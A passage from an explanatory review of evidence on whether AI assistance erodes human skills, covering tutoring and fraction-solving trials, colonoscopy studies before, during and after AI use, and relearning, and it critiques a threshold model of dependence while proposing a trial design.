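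Students using the ordinary version of the AI did 48% better on practice problems than the textbook group, and those using the tutor version did 127% better. On a later exam without help, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the tutor version largely avoided this loss. Bastani and colleagues think that students used the ordinary version as a "crutch" and so learned less from practising.

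Each session had its own exam on the material just practised, so the 17% is an average gap in learning. The enrichment-paradox model treats it as a cumulative loss of existing skill over four sessions. Park, Kim and Han also write that the students who kept some practice "recovered fully", but these students had not lost any skill. Nobody tested whether the other students caught up later.

### The trials of 2026

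Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, some people solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, then lost it without warning and faced three more. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

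That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this filter by copying answers. The filter therefore removed 43 of the 163 unaided participants but only 6 of the 191 with AI. The second experiment, with 667 people, tested everyone before the AI became available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

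The loss was largest among people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as those who had worked alone. People chose how to use the AI, so some of this difference may come from existing differences between the groups.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for adults to forget fractions. More likely, people who copied answers missed the practice the others got and became less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues worry that such effects could build up over months of use, which is possible, but they did not test it.

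Other recent studies disagree about whether there is even a short-term loss:

- In *Borrowed or kept?*, people who had been told to adopt AI text in a writing task reasoned worse 20 minutes later than people who had never used AI. Those who had to commit to their own position first did not.
- *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm once the assistant was gone. Some of the gains remained, at least in a test immediately afterwards.
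- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. They decided for themselves whether to ask, so they may have been weaker from the start.
- Trainee surgeons in *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* practised stitching with an AI that showed them how an expert would move. They also did better than other trainees in three tests without guidance.

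How people use AI seems to explain some of the disagreement. People who receive finished answers tend to learn less, while those who receive hints or a demonstration often lose nothing. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that in earlier work, assistants that hold back answers had prevented losses but had not been shown to help people learn more than they would have without AI.

### Doctors before, during and after AI

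The strongest evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that nineteen experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

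The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor can find. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

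A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no such decline in their unaided examinations while AI was in use. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Only one of these studies took the AI away and then kept measuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the share of patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

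| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant before-and-after change in either group. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen's team suggests that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone, because those doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked unaided.

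The result is evidence against a large and lasting loss. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate for adenomas, 0.69, lies outside that interval, but the interval still includes a fall of nearly a quarter in the odds. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Nobody tested the Norwegian doctors unaided during the AI period, so they may have lost some skill and regained it, or never lost any.

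### Other evidence on recovery

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study of people judging whether news was true, comes closest to measuring a loss and recovery of skill in the same people. Their accuracy without help fell by 7.7 percentage points per step when measured straight after AI use, but by only 3.5 points per step when measured at the start of each session. The paper attributes the difference to "some recovery between sessions". The recovery was incomplete, since accuracy at the start of sessions still fell. The study had no long period without AI.

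Research on skill loss unrelated to AI suggests that people can relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, people who had learned to stitch under a microscope tried again after a year. They were slower at first, but on a second attempt immediately afterwards they worked about as fast as they had at the end of their training. The quality of their stitching also improved, but not to its earlier level.

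The enrichment-paradox model leaves out this effect. Its learning rate depends only on a person's current skill, so a surgeon who has declined to a beginner's level would need as long as a beginner to improve. If relearning is usually faster, people would recover sooner than the model predicts, at least while those who once had the skill are still working, but a generation that never learned it would not benefit.

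### Effort that moves to other skills

Even if people lose the skills they delegate, they may put the time they save into something more useful. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an opinion paper on medicine, notes that AI can take over a doctor's documentation, billing and scheduling. A doctor who forgets how to code a bill but spends an extra hour a day with patients has probably become a better doctor. Storm and Stone's experiment with saved word lists is a small example of the same exchange.

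Park, Kim and Han tested this argument by adding a second skill to the model. If AI can do only the first skill, and people spend all the time they save on the second, their average skill ends slightly higher than before. If AI can do both, human ability in both collapses. They conclude that moving to other skills delays dependence but does not prevent it.

Their reply is strongest for paid work, where an employer usually wants the result, whoever produces it. If AI becomes better and cheaper at each new task people move to, they may never do one long enough to become good at it. That could happen within a career, as when a translator moves into editing machine translations and then finds that AI can edit too.

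But the result depends on the rule that people give up whatever a machine does better. Computers have long been better at chess than any person, yet millions of people still practise it because they want to play it themselves. The model also has only two skills, and its people can't invent a third. The paper calls its argument "comparative advantage", but as economists use the term, people don't have to be better than the machine at anything. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, as long as computing time is limited, it can make economic sense to leave some work to people even if AI would do all of it better. But that work might be the dullest part of the job, so it might not preserve demanding skills.

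None of the trials above measured what people did with the effort they saved. A fair test would have to record the skills they gained as well as the ones they lost.

### An experiment to find the threshold

Park, Kim and Han name two predictions that could distinguish their model from gradual decline. Unaided skill should drop suddenly at some level of AI capability, and recovery after AI is withdrawn should be far slower than the loss. The second prediction needs changing, because in their equations everyone recovers if AI is withdrawn for long enough. Their model differs from gradual decline in what happens when AI is reintroduced.

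A trial could randomly assign several hundred people in one occupation to AI assistants of five different strengths, with a sixth group that gets none. After a year or more, the researchers would withdraw the assistants and test everyone without AI every month. They would then retrain people to different levels, chosen at random, return the same assistants, and let people decide how much to use them. The two accounts predict different results:

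| | Gradual decline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill across the five groups | Falls smoothly as the AI gets stronger | Drops sharply between two neighbouring strengths |
| People in a group near the drop | Spread around one average | Split into a skilled cluster and an unskilled one |
| After retraining, with AI available again | Skill returns to the same level whatever the retraining | People retrained past a certain level stay skilled, and the rest slide back |

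The monthly tests would also measure the learning rate α directly, and with it how long recovery takes. The group without AI is necessary because people improve or decline over a year for other reasons. The researchers should pay participants for correct answers. Otherwise, they might mistake a loss of effort, like the one Liu and colleagues found, for a loss of skill.

Such a trial would be hard to run in medicine. To have the usual 80% chance of finding a fall in polyp detection from 28% to 25%, it would need about 3,400 examinations in each group per round of tests, and more to allow for differences between doctors. A trial in programming or translation would be easier, because each person can complete many short tasks in a day and mistakes in a test do not harm patients.
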